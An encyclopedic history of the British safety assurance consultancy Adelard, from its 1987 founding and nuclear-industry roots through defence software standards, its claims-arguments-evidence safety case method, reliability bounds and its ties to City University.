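# The history of Adelard, the British safety assurance consultancy, from 1987 to its years in NCC Group

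## The founding of Adelard in 1987 and its roots in nuclear power

Adelard is a small London consultancy that judges whether computer-based systems are safe enough to use. It began in 1987, and its leading figures came from research in the British electricity industry. In *Security Informed Safety* (2019), its founder Robin Bloomfield listed nuclear, rail, defence, aviation, financial and medical organisations among its clients. The cyber security company NCC Group has owned it since 21 April 2022, according to NCC Group's *Acquisition of Adelard LLP*.

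From the start, Adelard worked on how to justify trust in software that protects people. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. A reactor protection system, for example, monitors measurements such as temperature and pressure and shuts the reactor down if they leave the safe range. Because the plant rarely needs it to act, engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed. At 1 in 1,000, the system would fail on average once in every thousand demands.

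In Britain the operator of a nuclear plant has to persuade a regulator that such a figure is good enough and true. It does so with a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is adequately safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) explains why British regulators came to prefer this to a rulebook. If an operator takes every measure on an official list and an accident still happens, the blame falls on the list and whoever wrote it, although the operator is legally responsible. Lists also go out of date, fastest where the technology is changing. A nuclear safety case instead examines the faults that could hurt someone and shows that the plant's defences keep their combined frequency acceptably low. When one of those defences is a computer, someone has to judge how far its software can be relied on and justify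 that judgement.

### Why testing runs out

An obvious way to measure a probability of failure on demand is to make many demands and count the failures. With a good system the count will be zero, and the tester has to work out how much that proves. If the true probability of failure is p and the tests are independent, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To be 99% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs enough tests that a system with p at exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass them all no more than 1% of the time. That means 0.999^n ≤ 0.01, so n is about 4,600. For 1 in 10,000, n is about 46,000. At ten minutes a test, 4,600 tests take about a month of continuous running and 46,000 take more than ten months.

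Even these figures are optimistic. They hold only if the tests resemble the demands that the real plant will make, in the right proportions, the tester recognises every wrong response, and the program never fails during the tests. Repairing the program after a failure makes it a different program, so the count of successful tests has to start again from zero.

Engineers need far fewer tests for a steel beam than for software, because a beam that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group of the government's nuclear safety advisers, attributes this difference to the discontinuous nature of discrete logic, in which a small change in the input or the code can produce quite different behaviour. The group told engineers to assume design faults even in programs of "surprisingly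 modest size and complexity". It thought the reliability that anyone could demonstrate for software was "quite modest", and advised against safety cases that needed more.

The best-known analyses of the limit on what testing can show, by NASA researchers and by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, appeared in 1993, six years after Adelard opened. Bloomfield and Bishop attribute the usual limit of 1 in 10,000 to what test technology could achieve, and point out that it does not allow for doubt about the assumptions behind the tests. Claims about software beyond that limit, and often claims well short of it, need other evidence, such as mathematical analysis of the code or experience in service, and an argument linking that evidence to the claim. Adelard built and assessed such arguments as a business.

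### The CEGB and Sizewell B

The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state body that generated electricity for England and Wales, had its own research laboratories. Bloomfield was a research officer there from 1976 to 1987 and worked on the design and validation of control and safety systems for nuclear power stations, according to his staff profile at City St George's, University of London, where he is a professor. Peter Bishop, a physicist, worked in process automation at the CEGB before moving into software reliability, according to his profile at the same university, then called City, University of London. A third colleague, Peter Froome, wrote with Bloomfield at the CEGB's Gravesend site.

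They were occupied with Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor that the CEGB planned for the Suffolk coast. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) reports that it was the first reactor in the UK with a programmable primary protection system. In June 1989 an MP put it to the government that the reactor's safety would depend solely on computers. The minister, Michael Spicer, partly denied this (Hansard, 1989). He said that the computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and that a secondary system without computers would protect against "the less unlikely faults". The plant would therefore have two different kinds of protection against the more frequent faults, but only the computer-based system against the rarest.

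Bloomfield and Bishop trace their later work on safety cases to all three men's involvement at the time of the Sizewell B public inquiry, for which the CEGB's 1982 safety report supplied the groundwork. They don't specify what that involvement was, and they were writing about themselves almost thirty years later. According to Bishop's profile, he was "heavily involved" in assessing the protection system's software. Adelard's 1998 safety case manual took some of its ideas about how to structure arguments from safety cases for the pressure vessels of reactors of the same type as Sizewell B.

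The three's papers give a clearer picture of what they were trying at the time. Two appeared in the same 1986 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*. In one, Bishop and several co-authors reported on the Project on Diverse Software, an experiment in which more than one program was written for the same task in the hope that the versions would not all fail together. By 1989 Bishop was writing about a reason why such versions might fail together.

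The other paper dealt with formal methods, which use mathematically precise notation to specify a system and reason about it. In *The application of formal methods to the assessment of high integrity software*, Bloomfield and Froome (1986) specified a prototype reactor protection system that was under assessment. They used VDM, the Vienna Development Method, which had grown out of work at IBM's laboratory in Vienna. Formal methods help partly because an analyst who has to turn an English requirement into mathematics finds each gap in it and has to ask someone about it. For example, "shut down if the reading stays high" leaves open how high, for how long, and what should happen if the sensor goes dead.

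Bloomfield and Froome then translated the specification into Prolog, a programming language based on logic, so that engineers could run it and check that it behaved as they intended. The translation also gave them a second program, derived in a different way from the prototype, for back-to-back testing, in which the tester feeds the same inputs to both programs and investigates every disagreement. This removes much of the work of calculating the correct result of each test by hand, but it does not expose mistakes that both programs share, such as an error in the original requirements. Bloomfield and Froome judged the technique visible, effective and superior to the informal alternatives, based on one case study that they had carried out themselves on a prototype.

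Verifying the real system was a much larger job. Westinghouse, the American supplier, had written about 100,000 lines of code without a formal specification, but the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the regulator, decided that the software still needed formal verification. According to Jones and Thomas, a team in Britain translated two layers of specification documents into mathematics by hand. It also wrote a program to convert the Westinghouse code into the input language of MALPAS, a tool that analyses code without running it. The work lasted from January 1989 to 1993, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million. Nuclear Electric, the company that took over the CEGB's nuclear stations, blamed the cost largely on the manual translation. Jones and Thomas consider the project an extreme case of keeping developers and verifiers apart and of leaving verification until late.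 Outside assessors often have no choice about this, because the code already exists when a client contacts them.

The operator had much more than the £7 million at stake, because the inspectorate would not permit fuel loading, then due in December 1993, until it had approved the safety case for the whole protection system, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The public had also taken an interest. By January 1993 the Department of Trade and Industry had received six letters from MPs on the subject and answered about 300 pre-printed postcards (Hansard, 1993). The British Computer Society sent the inspectorate an open letter suggesting ways to reassure the society's members. The inspectorate considered that the letter raised no new safety issues, according to a parliamentary answer that March (Hansard, 1993).

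Adelard was in business throughout these years, but Jones and Thomas mention no role for it in the verification. The sources link the firm to Sizewell B only through the three men's time at the CEGB, and they mention no contract for Adelard itself.

### The founders, the legal form and the name

Bloomfield is the only founder the sources name. According to his university profile, he left the CEGB in 1987 and founded Adelard the same year. The profile also describes him as "a founder member", which suggests that there were others.

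Bishop probably joined Adelard in the first half of the 1990s, although writers often name him as a co-founder. His profile places him in the research laboratories of the CEGB and then of National Power, which was formed when the government broke up the CEGB around 1990, so he did not leave in 1987 to start a consultancy. His publications also fit a later date. Between 1988 and 1991 he wrote mostly with F. D. Pullen, another collaborator from his CEGB years, and the first joint paper with Bloomfield on his list dates from 1995. A joint paper is weak evidence of a shared employer, however, and his profile gives his post as chief scientist but no starting date.

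Froome is the more likely co-founder. He was writing with Bloomfield at the CEGB a year before the firm opened, and he co-wrote the firm's manual in 1998. This evidence is circumstantial, and it is equally consistent with him joining a year or two after the firm opened. Published sources do not establish who else, if anyone, founded the firm with Bloomfield.

The firm cannot have begun as "Adelard LLP", the name most later descriptions use, because limited liability partnerships (LLPs), which limit the partners' personal liability for the firm's debts, have been available in Britain only since April 2001. Pages that date Adelard LLP to 1987, such as the University of Edinburgh's *Partners*, combine the founding date of the business with its later legal form. The 1998 report of the nuclear study group gives Bloomfield's address as "Adelard, London", and by 2010 he and Bishop were signing as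 Adelard LLP. The firm therefore became an LLP between 2001 and 2010, but its own descriptions give no closer date.

Adelard's *Historical notes* compare the company with Adelard of Bath, the twelfth-century scholar who helped bring Arabic numerals to a Europe that still used Roman ones. In this comparison, the company wants people to adopt a better notation for describing software. This suggests where the name came from, although the firm does not explicitly say so. The comparison fits a founder whose last well-known paper before 1987 was about writing specifications in VDM.

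### SafeIT and the first government work

The earliest Adelard commission with a clear public record came from the Department of Trade and Industry. In 1990 the department published *SafeIT*, a consultation document on the safety of computer-controlled systems. Bloomfield, who had been at Adelard for three years, wrote it. A companion volume on a framework for standards, which he wrote with J. Brazendale, followed the same year.

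According to Bloomfield and Bishop, a government advisory council had reported in 1986 on software as a key to British competitiveness, and studies by the engineering institutions and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, had looked at software in safety-related systems. In 1988 an interdepartmental committee on software engineering set up a working group on safety. Its members came from eleven bodies, including the HSE, the Ministry of Defence, the Civil Aviation Authority, the Department of Health and the CEGB. The group's stated motive was to anticipate hazards that rapid technical change might bring, and it disclaimed any "recognition of particular present dangers". No accident had prompted its work. The HSE led the work, with support from the Department of Trade and Industry, and it resulted in *SafeIT*.

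A former CEGB engineer was a natural choice of author because nuclear power had been working on the problem longer than most industries. From the late 1970s, a European working group on industrial computer systems, which Bloomfield chaired at one time, wrote guidelines that went into the first international standard on software for nuclear safety systems, in 1986. Bishop edited the group's directory of techniques, which appeared in the same year as *SafeIT*. A department that wanted advice on computers in trains or hospitals could find people in this circle who had already worked through the same questions for reactors.

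*SafeIT* identified four areas where government and industry needed to act together: standards and certification, research and development, technology transfer, and education and training. It is hard to judge how much came of it, because the fullest account is by its own author. Coordination was still incomplete eight years later, when Littlewood and colleagues, including Bloomfield, found evidence that a safety case from one British industry might not be acceptable in another.

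## Defence standards and the safety case method, 1989 to 2002

While Bloomfield was working on *SafeIT*, the Ministry of Defence was writing its own rules for software in defence equipment. In April 1989 a minister told Parliament that the ministry had to develop a standard because no adequate one existed (Hansard, 1989). Bloomfield and Bishop add that the ministry had found defects in systems already in service, that its supply chain was changing dramatically and that it was losing scientific staff.

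The draft of Defence Standard 00-55 came out that May. It would require suppliers to specify safety-critical software in a formal notation, verify it mathematically and test it statistically. According to Hansard, the minister had told MPs a few weeks earlier that consultation would settle how much of this was compulsory. Several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw the draft, but it issued 00-55 as an interim standard in April 1991. The interim standard kept formal methods compulsory in what Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, called "a large, influential UK industrial sector". Tierney (1991), in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, found that the standard had become a forum for the fears and aspirations of people who worked on safety-critical software, mostly because it required formal methods.

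A companion standard, 00-56, covered hazard analysis and the classification of systems by how much safety depended on them. Bloomfield and Bishop say the ministry saw the need for it partly because people were trying to classify systems as not safety-critical, which would have put them outside 00-55. That cannot fully explain the standard's origin. Geary, in *Safety Management*, an article from inside the ministry, dates the start of work on 00-56 to early 1989, before the draft of 00-55 was public, and says 00-56 was based on the existing procedures of a large defence contractor.

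The full version of 00-55 replaced the interim one in August 1997. It still required formal methods, but it also required the supplier to produce a software safety case. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, quotes the standard's definition of this as a "well-organised and reasoned justification", based on objective evidence, that the software meets or will meet its safety requirements. According to Bloomfield and Bishop, no earlier standard had explicitly required such a case. They consider it a radical departure that gave suppliers some flexibility, which mattered after industry's comments on the interim version. Suppliers could combine several kinds of evidence, but the standard usually preferred deterministic evidence, such as a proof, to statistics, and direct evidence to indirect. The standard, which the Ministry of Defence published as *Requirements for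 Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), also had a clause on the independent safety auditor, an outside assessor who judges whether a system's safety requirements are adequate and are met.

Bloomfield and Bishop wrote in 2010 that Adelard drafted the safety case requirements in the defence standards. The evidence comes from the firm, and its wording became stronger over the years. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) said only that 00-55 had incorporated some of their concepts. *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra) said that Adelard had "contributed to" several of the ministry's standards. The claim to have drafted the requirements is plausible, because the three statements are compatible and the firm had published similar ideas two years before the 1997 standard. Independent accounts do not settle it,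 because Tierney was writing six years before the requirement appeared and Geary was writing about 00-56.

The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete in April 2005, expecting 00-56 to cover software as well. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) reports that usable guidance "proved elusive", that suppliers and others kept downloading the old standard in large numbers, and that the ministry decided to bring it back.

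### From SHIP to the ASCAD manual

Adelard developed its safety case method with research money. The European Commission supported a project called SHIP under a programme on major industrial hazards, and Bishop and Bloomfield published the project's approach to safety cases in 1995. The British nuclear companies Scottish Nuclear, Nuclear Electric, Magnox Electric and British Nuclear Fuels then paid for further development in a project called QUARC. In 1998 the firm put the results into the Adelard Safety Case Development manual, ASCAD, by Bloomfield, Bishop, Froome and C. C. M. Jones.

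The manual defines a safety case as "a documented body of evidence" that makes "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is adequately safe. The argument covers only one use in one setting, since the same program can be safe in one plant and dangerous in another. When the ministry revised 00-56 in 2004, it put the argument first, defining a safety case as a structured argument supported by a body of evidence. In 2010 Bloomfield and Bishop wrote that ASCAD was still the only safety case development manual, but their reference list includes one that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, published in 2006 under almost the same title.

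Much of the method concerns when to write the case. Bishop and Bloomfield complained in 1998 that developers treated it as a "bolt-on" and often wrote it after building the system. They cited the Darlington reactor in Canada, where assessing the software of the computer-based protection system took around 50 person-years, probably more than developing it, and the delay to the reactor's start-up lost many millions of dollars in income. They advised developers to draft an outline case alongside each candidate design, and to reject designs whose safety would be too expensive to demonstrate. Their rules of thumb were to keep the design simple, avoid novelty and make sure the evidence would be available.

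The structure of a safety case resembles a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. In Toulmin's model, a claim is supported by grounds, which are particular facts. A warrant is the general rule that connects the grounds to the claim, and backing is the reason to trust that rule. For example, an engineer might claim that a beam will hold ten tonnes, on the grounds that it is steel of a certain thickness. The warrant is a formula for the strength of beams, and the backing is the mechanics and experiments behind the formula. In Adelard's scheme of claims, arguments and evidence (CAE), the claim remains, the grounds become the evidence, and the warrant and backing together form the argument.

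Adelard has given two accounts of Toulmin's influence on its safety case method. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra said ASCAD was based on Toulmin's work and the firm's experience of real safety cases. Six years later, Bloomfield and Bishop said they had developed the approach "somewhat independently". The 1998 paper fits the later account better, since it does not mention Toulmin and calls the linking rule an "inference". But it cites only the firm's own projects and software, so the omission is weak evidence.

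### A small safety case

Suppose that a tank holds a flammable liquid, and a computer closes the inlet valve if the level rises too high. The operator claims that this shut-off system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. A case for that claim, with invented figures, could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system fails less than once in 1,000 demands | The two claims below | The system fails only if the equipment or the program fails, so its chance of failure is at most the sum of the two |
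| The sensor, computer and valve fail less than once in 2,000 demands | Failure records from other plants; yearly inspections | The equipment is the same and the duty is similar, so the records apply here |
| The program fails less than once in 2,000 demands | 9,200 tests without a failure; analysis of the code | A program that failed once in 2,000 demands would pass this many tests only 1% of the time, if the tests are independent and resemble real demands |

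The argument in the top row changes how much evidence the operator needs. Because the equipment may account for half of the permitted failures, the program has to meet a target of 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, which takes 9,200 tests instead of 4,600. Without the argument, an operator could easily file 4,600 test reports under the main claim and not realise that twice as many were needed.

The code analysis supports one of the conditions in the bottom row. Testers will probably restart the program before each test, but in the plant it runs for months. A counter that overflows after fifty days would never cause a failure in the tests, but could stop the program while the tank was filling. If the analysis shows that the program keeps no information from one demand to the next, the tests are a fair sample of its behaviour in long use.

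A reviewer can accept every test result and still reject the claim. The testers may have simulated a slow rise in level when a real overflow would be fast. The failure records may come from valves that handled clean water, but this liquid leaves deposits. The analysts may have examined the source code and missed a fault that the compiler introduced. Or the specification may give the wrong danger level, so both the testers and the analysts checked the program against the wrong value.

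Bishop and Bloomfield recommended supporting an important claim with two or more independent arguments, so that it could survive a flaw in one of them. Later research showed that this helps, but less than multiplying the doubts together suggests. Bloomfield and Bishop warn that if two arguments each leave a 10% doubt about the claim, the two together cannot be expected to reduce it to 1%. That would require the arguments to fail independently, and in the tank example the wrong danger level would undermine both.

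### The worst-case bound

The test count in the tank example goes back to zero whenever a developer repairs the program. Most programs fail and improve with use, and Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long-Term Reliability-Growth Prediction*, derived an upper limit on their expected failure rate. If a program has N faults when it enters use, its expected failure rate after operating time t is at most N/(et), where e is about 2.718.

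The formula comes from considering a single fault that causes λ failures per hour. The chance that it has caused no failure in t hours, and so is still in the program, is e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is therefore λe^(−λt). This is small if λ is high, because the fault has almost certainly been found already, and small if λ is very low, because the fault rarely causes a failure. The contribution is greatest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), so N faults can contribute at most N/(et).

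For a program that starts with 10 faults, the bound after 1,000 hours is 10/2,718, or one failure in about 272 hours. After 10,000 hours it is one failure in about 2,718 hours. The same reasoning applies to demands. With 10 initial faults, the bound reaches 1 in 1,000 after about 3,700 demands. Reaching the same figure by testing takes 4,600 tests, but this gives 99% confidence and requires no estimate of the number of faults. The bound limits only an average, and its accuracy depends on the value of N.

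The derivation assumes that every failure reveals its fault, that developers remove the fault at once without adding another, and that people use the program in the same way throughout. Real maintenance often falls short of this. N is also unknown, so an assessor has to estimate it, for example from the number of faults in similar programs. If the estimate is half the true value, the bound will also be half what it should be. The method is attractive because an assessor who has a value for N can calculate the bound for any future date before the program has run.

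The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that all N faults have the most harmful failure rate for a given time. Bishop and Bloomfield later assumed a more realistic spread of failure rates and obtained a less pessimistic figure in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*.

### DUST-EXPERT

In the mid-1990s Adelard had to make a safety case for a product of its own. Fine dust, such as flour, can explode inside industrial plant, so engineers fit vents to release the pressure before the vessel bursts. The HSE had research software that advised on vent design and wanted a version fit for wider use, which Adelard built under the name DUST-EXPERT. Clement, Cottam and colleagues describe the work in *The Development of a Commercial “Shrink-Wrapped Application” to Safety Integrity Level 2*. They treated the program as safety-related,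 although it controls nothing, because people rarely double-check a number from a computer, and a vent of the wrong size can kill. They used accident data to decide that it should meet safety integrity level 2, the second lowest of four levels in the international standard IEC 61508.

The team specified the whole program in VDM, the formal notation that Bloomfield and Froome had used at the CEGB, and translated the specification by hand into Prolog. They wrote the user interface in C++. The safety case made six claims, about correctness, accuracy, security, ease of modification, safe failure and usability, and the team designed some features to support them. For example, the program repeats each calculation with values slightly above and below those the user entered. If the results differ by more than 3%, it displays the range as a warning that the answer may be unreliable.

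For the main tests, the team generated 3,800 random sets of inputs, weighted towards the calculations that HSE staff used most. They compared the program's answers with those from an executable version of the VDM specification, which ran on a different processor and operating system. All 3,800 matched. If the specification is right and the inputs are realistic, the usual formula gives about 98% confidence that the program is wrong less than once in 1,000 uses.

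The first of those conditions is important because Adelard had derived the program from the same specification that it used to check the answers, so a mistake in the specification would appear in both. Something like this happened twice, when the program and the specification gave the same negative answer. Clement and colleagues traced the problem to badly chosen limits on the calculations. They also found that the program crashed after a user opened about 160 calculation windows in one session, because a variable overflowed.

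At the end of testing the team knew of 31 faults in about 33,400 lines of code, or just under one per thousand lines. They considered only one even remotely relevant to safety, a fault that let users get round the password on parts of the database. A few more faults emerged after release, none related to safety. These are good results for a commercial Windows program of the 1990s, but Adelard's staff reported them, and the project's independent safety assessor was also an Adelard employee. The paper gives no figures on how engineers used the program or whether its advice prevented any explosions.

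### York's notation and ASCE

Researchers at the University of York were working on the same problem. Tim Kelly, who developed York's Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in his 1998 doctoral thesis, had reviewed safety cases with hundreds of pages of analysis and almost no explanation of what it proved. He partly blamed prose, because many engineers do not write clearly, cross-references interrupt the reasoning, and two readers can understand the same argument differently.

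GSN presents the argument as a diagram. A goal in GSN corresponds to a claim in CAE, a solution to evidence, and a strategy roughly to an argument. In one of Kelly's examples, the top goal is that the control logic of an industrial press is free of faults. One strategy is to show that the logic meets every safety requirement, and another is to show that it can't cause any of the identified software hazards. Separate symbols record the context, such as the list of hazards that the second strategy relies on.

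CAE also has diagrams, but Bloomfield and Bishop want most of the reasoning in text. They argue that context and assumptions are often too complicated for boxes, and that a purely graphical version would be both simplistic and verbose. Kelly's complaint about engineers' prose applies to this approach. On the other hand, a GSN user may divide a goal straight into smaller goals without stating a strategy, and the reader then has to guess why the smaller goals are enough. CAE has a separate place for that reason, although people do not always fill it in. Bloomfield and Bishop admit that in practice, with either notation, "argumentation is seldom explicit".

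GSN won more users in defence. By 2003 Kelly could list GSN safety cases for the Eurofighter's avionics, the Hawk aircraft and submarine propulsion, as well as the Jubilee Line extension on the London Underground. Bloomfield and Bishop, who say Adelard wrote the safety case requirements for British defence, acknowledged in 2010 that GSN was the dominant approach in that sector. Their acknowledgement is credible because they had no commercial reason to exaggerate a rival's success.

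Adelard could still sell software to GSN users, because its Assurance and Safety Case Environment (ASCE) supports both notations. An engineer uses it to draw the structure of a case and link each item to its supporting documents, such as test reports. Tools of this type also help engineers track the state of the evidence and the effects of a change. If a developer modifies the program in the tank example, the 9,200 tests no longer apply, and the engineer can trace which claims have lost their support.

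ASCE was probably released between early 1998 and mid-2002. In February 1998 Bishop and Bloomfield were demonstrating an earlier tool, Linkbase, which ran in a web browser, and still planned to add a way of linking arguments to evidence. Luke Emmet and George Cleland presented the ideas behind ASCE at a conference in June 2002. York had an earlier tool, the Safety Argument Manager, which John McDermid described in 1994.

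## The link with City and the work for regulated industries

Bloomfield and Bishop, Adelard's two senior figures, have jointly held a chair at City, the London university now called City St George's, since the start of the 2000s. They belong to its Centre for Software Reliability (CSR), which studies how to estimate the chance that complex systems will fail. The university dates Bloomfield's appointment to 2000, but *Reducing risk in computer-based systems by using a "claims, arguments evidence" framework*, its 2021 submission to the national assessment of university research, gives 2001 for both men. They hold the post part-time, and Bloomfield spends most of his time at Adelard, though he also headed CSR from 2003 to 2011.

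For a time the two organisations had the same address. In a joint paper in 2004, Bishop and colleagues, including Sofia Guerra, who worked only for Adelard, gave their address as the Drysdale Building on City's campus in Northampton Square. By 2021 the firm had its own office nearby, in Pine Street, according to an Adelard presentation (2021).

Much of the research money came from organisations that also needed the results. In 2010 Bloomfield and Bishop thanked the Control and Instrumentation Nuclear Industry Forum (CINIF), through which the British nuclear industry pays for shared research, as well as the HSE and two EU research programmes. City, University of London listed £700,000 from EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, among the grants behind its 2021 submission. One EU project, Cemsis (2001 to 2004), looked for cheaper ways to modernise nuclear control systems with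 commercial technology. It produced guidance on justifying such systems, which the partners tried out in industrial case studies. Consultancy also gave the researchers material to study, because clients' safety cases showed how engineers argued in practice.

### Two arguments for one claim

The best-documented joint result concerns safety cases that support a claim with two separate arguments. The case for Sizewell B's protection system did this, and the 1997 version of 00-55 suggested pairing a mathematical proof with statistical testing. Nobody had a theory of how much confidence the second argument added. Bloomfield and Littlewood began to develop one in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004). Two nuclear operators, British Energy and BNFL Magnox, and a government research council supported the work.

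Suppose that each of the two arguments is a proof, so the claim is certain if either argument's assumptions are true, and that each set of assumptions has a 10% chance of being false. The claim is then in doubt only if both sets are false. The chance of that is 10% multiplied by the chance that the second set is false given that the first is. For the result to be 1%, the second set must still have a 10% chance of being false when the first is false, so finding a mistake in the first argument would not change anyone's opinion of the second.

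Bloomfield and Littlewood thought that unreasonable. An engineer who discovers that the tests did not resemble real operation will suspect that the team misunderstood the plant, and will therefore also trust its formal specification less. If the discovery raised doubt about the second set of assumptions from 10% to 50%, the two arguments together would leave a doubt of 5%.

Statistical tests leave some doubt even when their assumptions are true. In the paper's main example that doubt is 10%, and the assumptions also have a 10% chance of being false. If false assumptions always make the claim false, which is a deliberately pessimistic simplification, the total doubt is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so one argument gives 81% confidence. With a second argument of the same kind, the doubt is r + 0.1(1 − r), where r is the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. This assumes that two sound arguments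 give no more confidence than one.

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false (r) | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10%: they always fail together | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1%: they fail independently | 89.1% |
| 0%: they never fail together | 90% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood derive the formula for a special case in which the two sets of assumptions can't both be true. This case is impossible if each set is 90% likely to be true, but the numbers are still correct, because counting two sound arguments as one leads to the same formula.

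That rule also caps confidence at 90%. If two sound arguments instead made the claim certain, confidence would be 97.2% with independent assumptions, which Bloomfield and Littlewood considered perhaps unrealistically optimistic. The exact percentages therefore depend heavily on the simplifications, but under either rule confidence falls as the chance of a shared mistake rises.

Adding a proof to the tests helps more than adding further tests, because a proof leaves no doubt if its assumptions hold. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, the tests and proof together give 98.1% confidence, compared with 81% for the tests alone and 90% for the proof alone. If there is a 5% chance that both sets of assumptions are false, the combined confidence is 94.5%.

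*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examined this combination in more detail. In one fairly plausible example, the second argument cut the doubt to a third. In others, a completely successful second argument lowered confidence. This could happen if, for instance, an assessor believed that a wrong, oversimplified specification was easier to satisfy than a correct one. A successful proof would then make the assessor more suspicious of the specification and of any tests that took their expected answers from it. Littlewood and Wright left open whether real experts' judgements would produce such effects.

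Assessors could not put their own numbers directly into these formulas. Bloomfield and Bishop acknowledged in 2010 that the work was not ready to be the basis for tools, partly because experts find it hard to express their beliefs as probabilities. In practice, engineers often marked the evidence in a diagram with traffic-light colours. The research was more useful for showing why assessors should avoid multiplying doubts together and should look for assumptions that two arguments share.

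### CAE Blocks

Bloomfield and Bishop also acknowledged broader weaknesses in current practice. Engineers usually broke claims down informally, with little guidance on which smaller claims to choose. Cases were costly to develop, and their quality depended heavily on the expertise of their writers and reviewers. In 2004 Bishop and colleagues described Adelard's own work, both the cases they assessed and those they wrote for clients, as "fairly informal".

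CAE Blocks were an attempt to make assurance cases less informal. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) proposed a small set of standard steps for building an argument. One block divides a claim into parts, for example by component or function. Another transfers a claim from one object to an equivalent one, such as from a model to the real system. The others make a vague claim precise, calculate one claim from others, or connect a claim directly to its evidence. Each block has a side condition, which the engineer must justify before relying on the block.

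In the tank example, suppose the valve must close within one second of the liquid reaching the danger level. An engineer divides this claim by component and shows that the sensor reacts within 0.2 seconds, the computer within 0.3 and the valve within 0.4. These add up to 0.9 seconds, so the side condition is that nothing else takes more than 0.1 seconds. If the computer reads the sensor only twice a second, a new reading may wait half a second, and the valve will then close too late even though every component met its target. In an informal case a reviewer could easily miss this, because three true claims under the main one look like a complete argument.

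The blocks grew out of work that Adelard was doing for the nuclear industry by 2010. The firm studied many safety cases and found only a few ways of dividing claims. It then used PVS, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to establish when each way was sound. An engineer could choose a type of step and work through a checklist for its side condition without repeating the mathematics.

This makes gaps between claims easier to find, but it does not improve poor evidence. Justifying the side conditions takes time, although reusing standard blocks may save some. According to City, University of London, the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the approach in 2018 as a core part of its guideline on assessing software in nuclear plants.

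Outsiders cannot repeat the study behind the blocks because most safety cases are confidential, which Bloomfield and Bishop attributed to security, commercial and other sensitivities. They pointed to some anonymised cases from Adelard and a public collection at the University of Virginia, but wrote that much of the research was unpublished too, and that this was "increasingly an issue". The secrecy also makes it hard for anyone outside the industry to check how often a case written with Adelard's method missed a serious fault, or whether other methods would have found it.

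### Who developed the method

In its 2021 submission, City, University of London stated that the method "has originated from research conducted in" CSR, but Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* credits the firm with developing the notation.

The dates suggest that Adelard, not CSR, originated the method. The SHIP paper of 1995 and the firm's manual of 1998 both appeared at least two years before either man had his post at City. The university itself dates the research behind its submission to between 2000 and 2017. In their 2010 account of the method's nuclear origins, Bloomfield and Bishop did not mention CSR as its source. However, Bloomfield knew CSR's researchers before he joined them. He and Littlewood were among the guest editors of a journal issue in 1994, and both served on the nuclear study group that reported in 1998. CSR may therefore have influenced the early method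 without originating it.

City had a reason to make the stronger claim. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), which helps determine how much public research money each university receives, credits effects outside academia only if the university's own research contributed to them. According to REF's *Similar case studies*, City said in the previous round, in 2014, that its academics had developed the approach and a company had commercialised it. The order was reversed for the original method, which Adelard was selling before its developers became professors.

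City has a better claim to credit for the later additions. In its submission, City at one point narrows the subject to a specific form of assurance case that combines CAE Blocks with mathematical models of risk. CSR's researchers did much of the work on those models, and Kateryna Netkachova, who co-wrote the paper on the blocks, was a research fellow at City. But Adelard had begun the underlying study of safety cases for the nuclear industry. Bloomfield and Bishop worked for both organisations, so the credit for their work after 2000 cannot be clearly divided between the two.

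City also cited the firm's software as evidence of influence. According to the vendor, more than 300 organisations worldwide were using ASCE, at least half of them with CAE. The figure could include a company with a single user as well as one that does all its safety work in the tool. Up to half of the organisations may have used only other notations, such as GSN, so the figure is better evidence of demand for the software than of the spread of Adelard's method.

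### What clients bought

Smart devices were a recurring problem in the nuclear industry. These are instruments, such as sensors, that contain software the buyer did not write and often cannot inspect. British practice is to justify such a device in two parts. Assessors first examine how the maker developed it, then independently check the finished product, for example by analysing its code and testing it statistically. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe the same division in the case for Sizewell B's protection system. To help assess makers, the industry produced a tool called Emphasis, which supports an initial comparison with the international standard IEC 61508.

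Adelard researched ways to assess these devices for the industry. Bishop and colleagues argued in 2004 that nobody could call a sensor safe in isolation, but an assessor could show that it "does what it says on the tin". The assessor's claims would cover its accuracy, speed, reliability and ways of failing, and whether it matched its published specification. The buyer would have to show separately that the sensor suited the intended job and would not interfere with other equipment.

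Even testing such a device is awkward, because it samples a continuous signal at moments that the tester does not control. The same test can produce slightly different answers that are all correct, so anyone running thousands of automatic tests has to work out in advance which range of answers is acceptable. Peter Bishop and Lukasz Cyra wrote two papers on this problem, in 2010 and 2012 (City St George's, *Professor Peter Bishop*).

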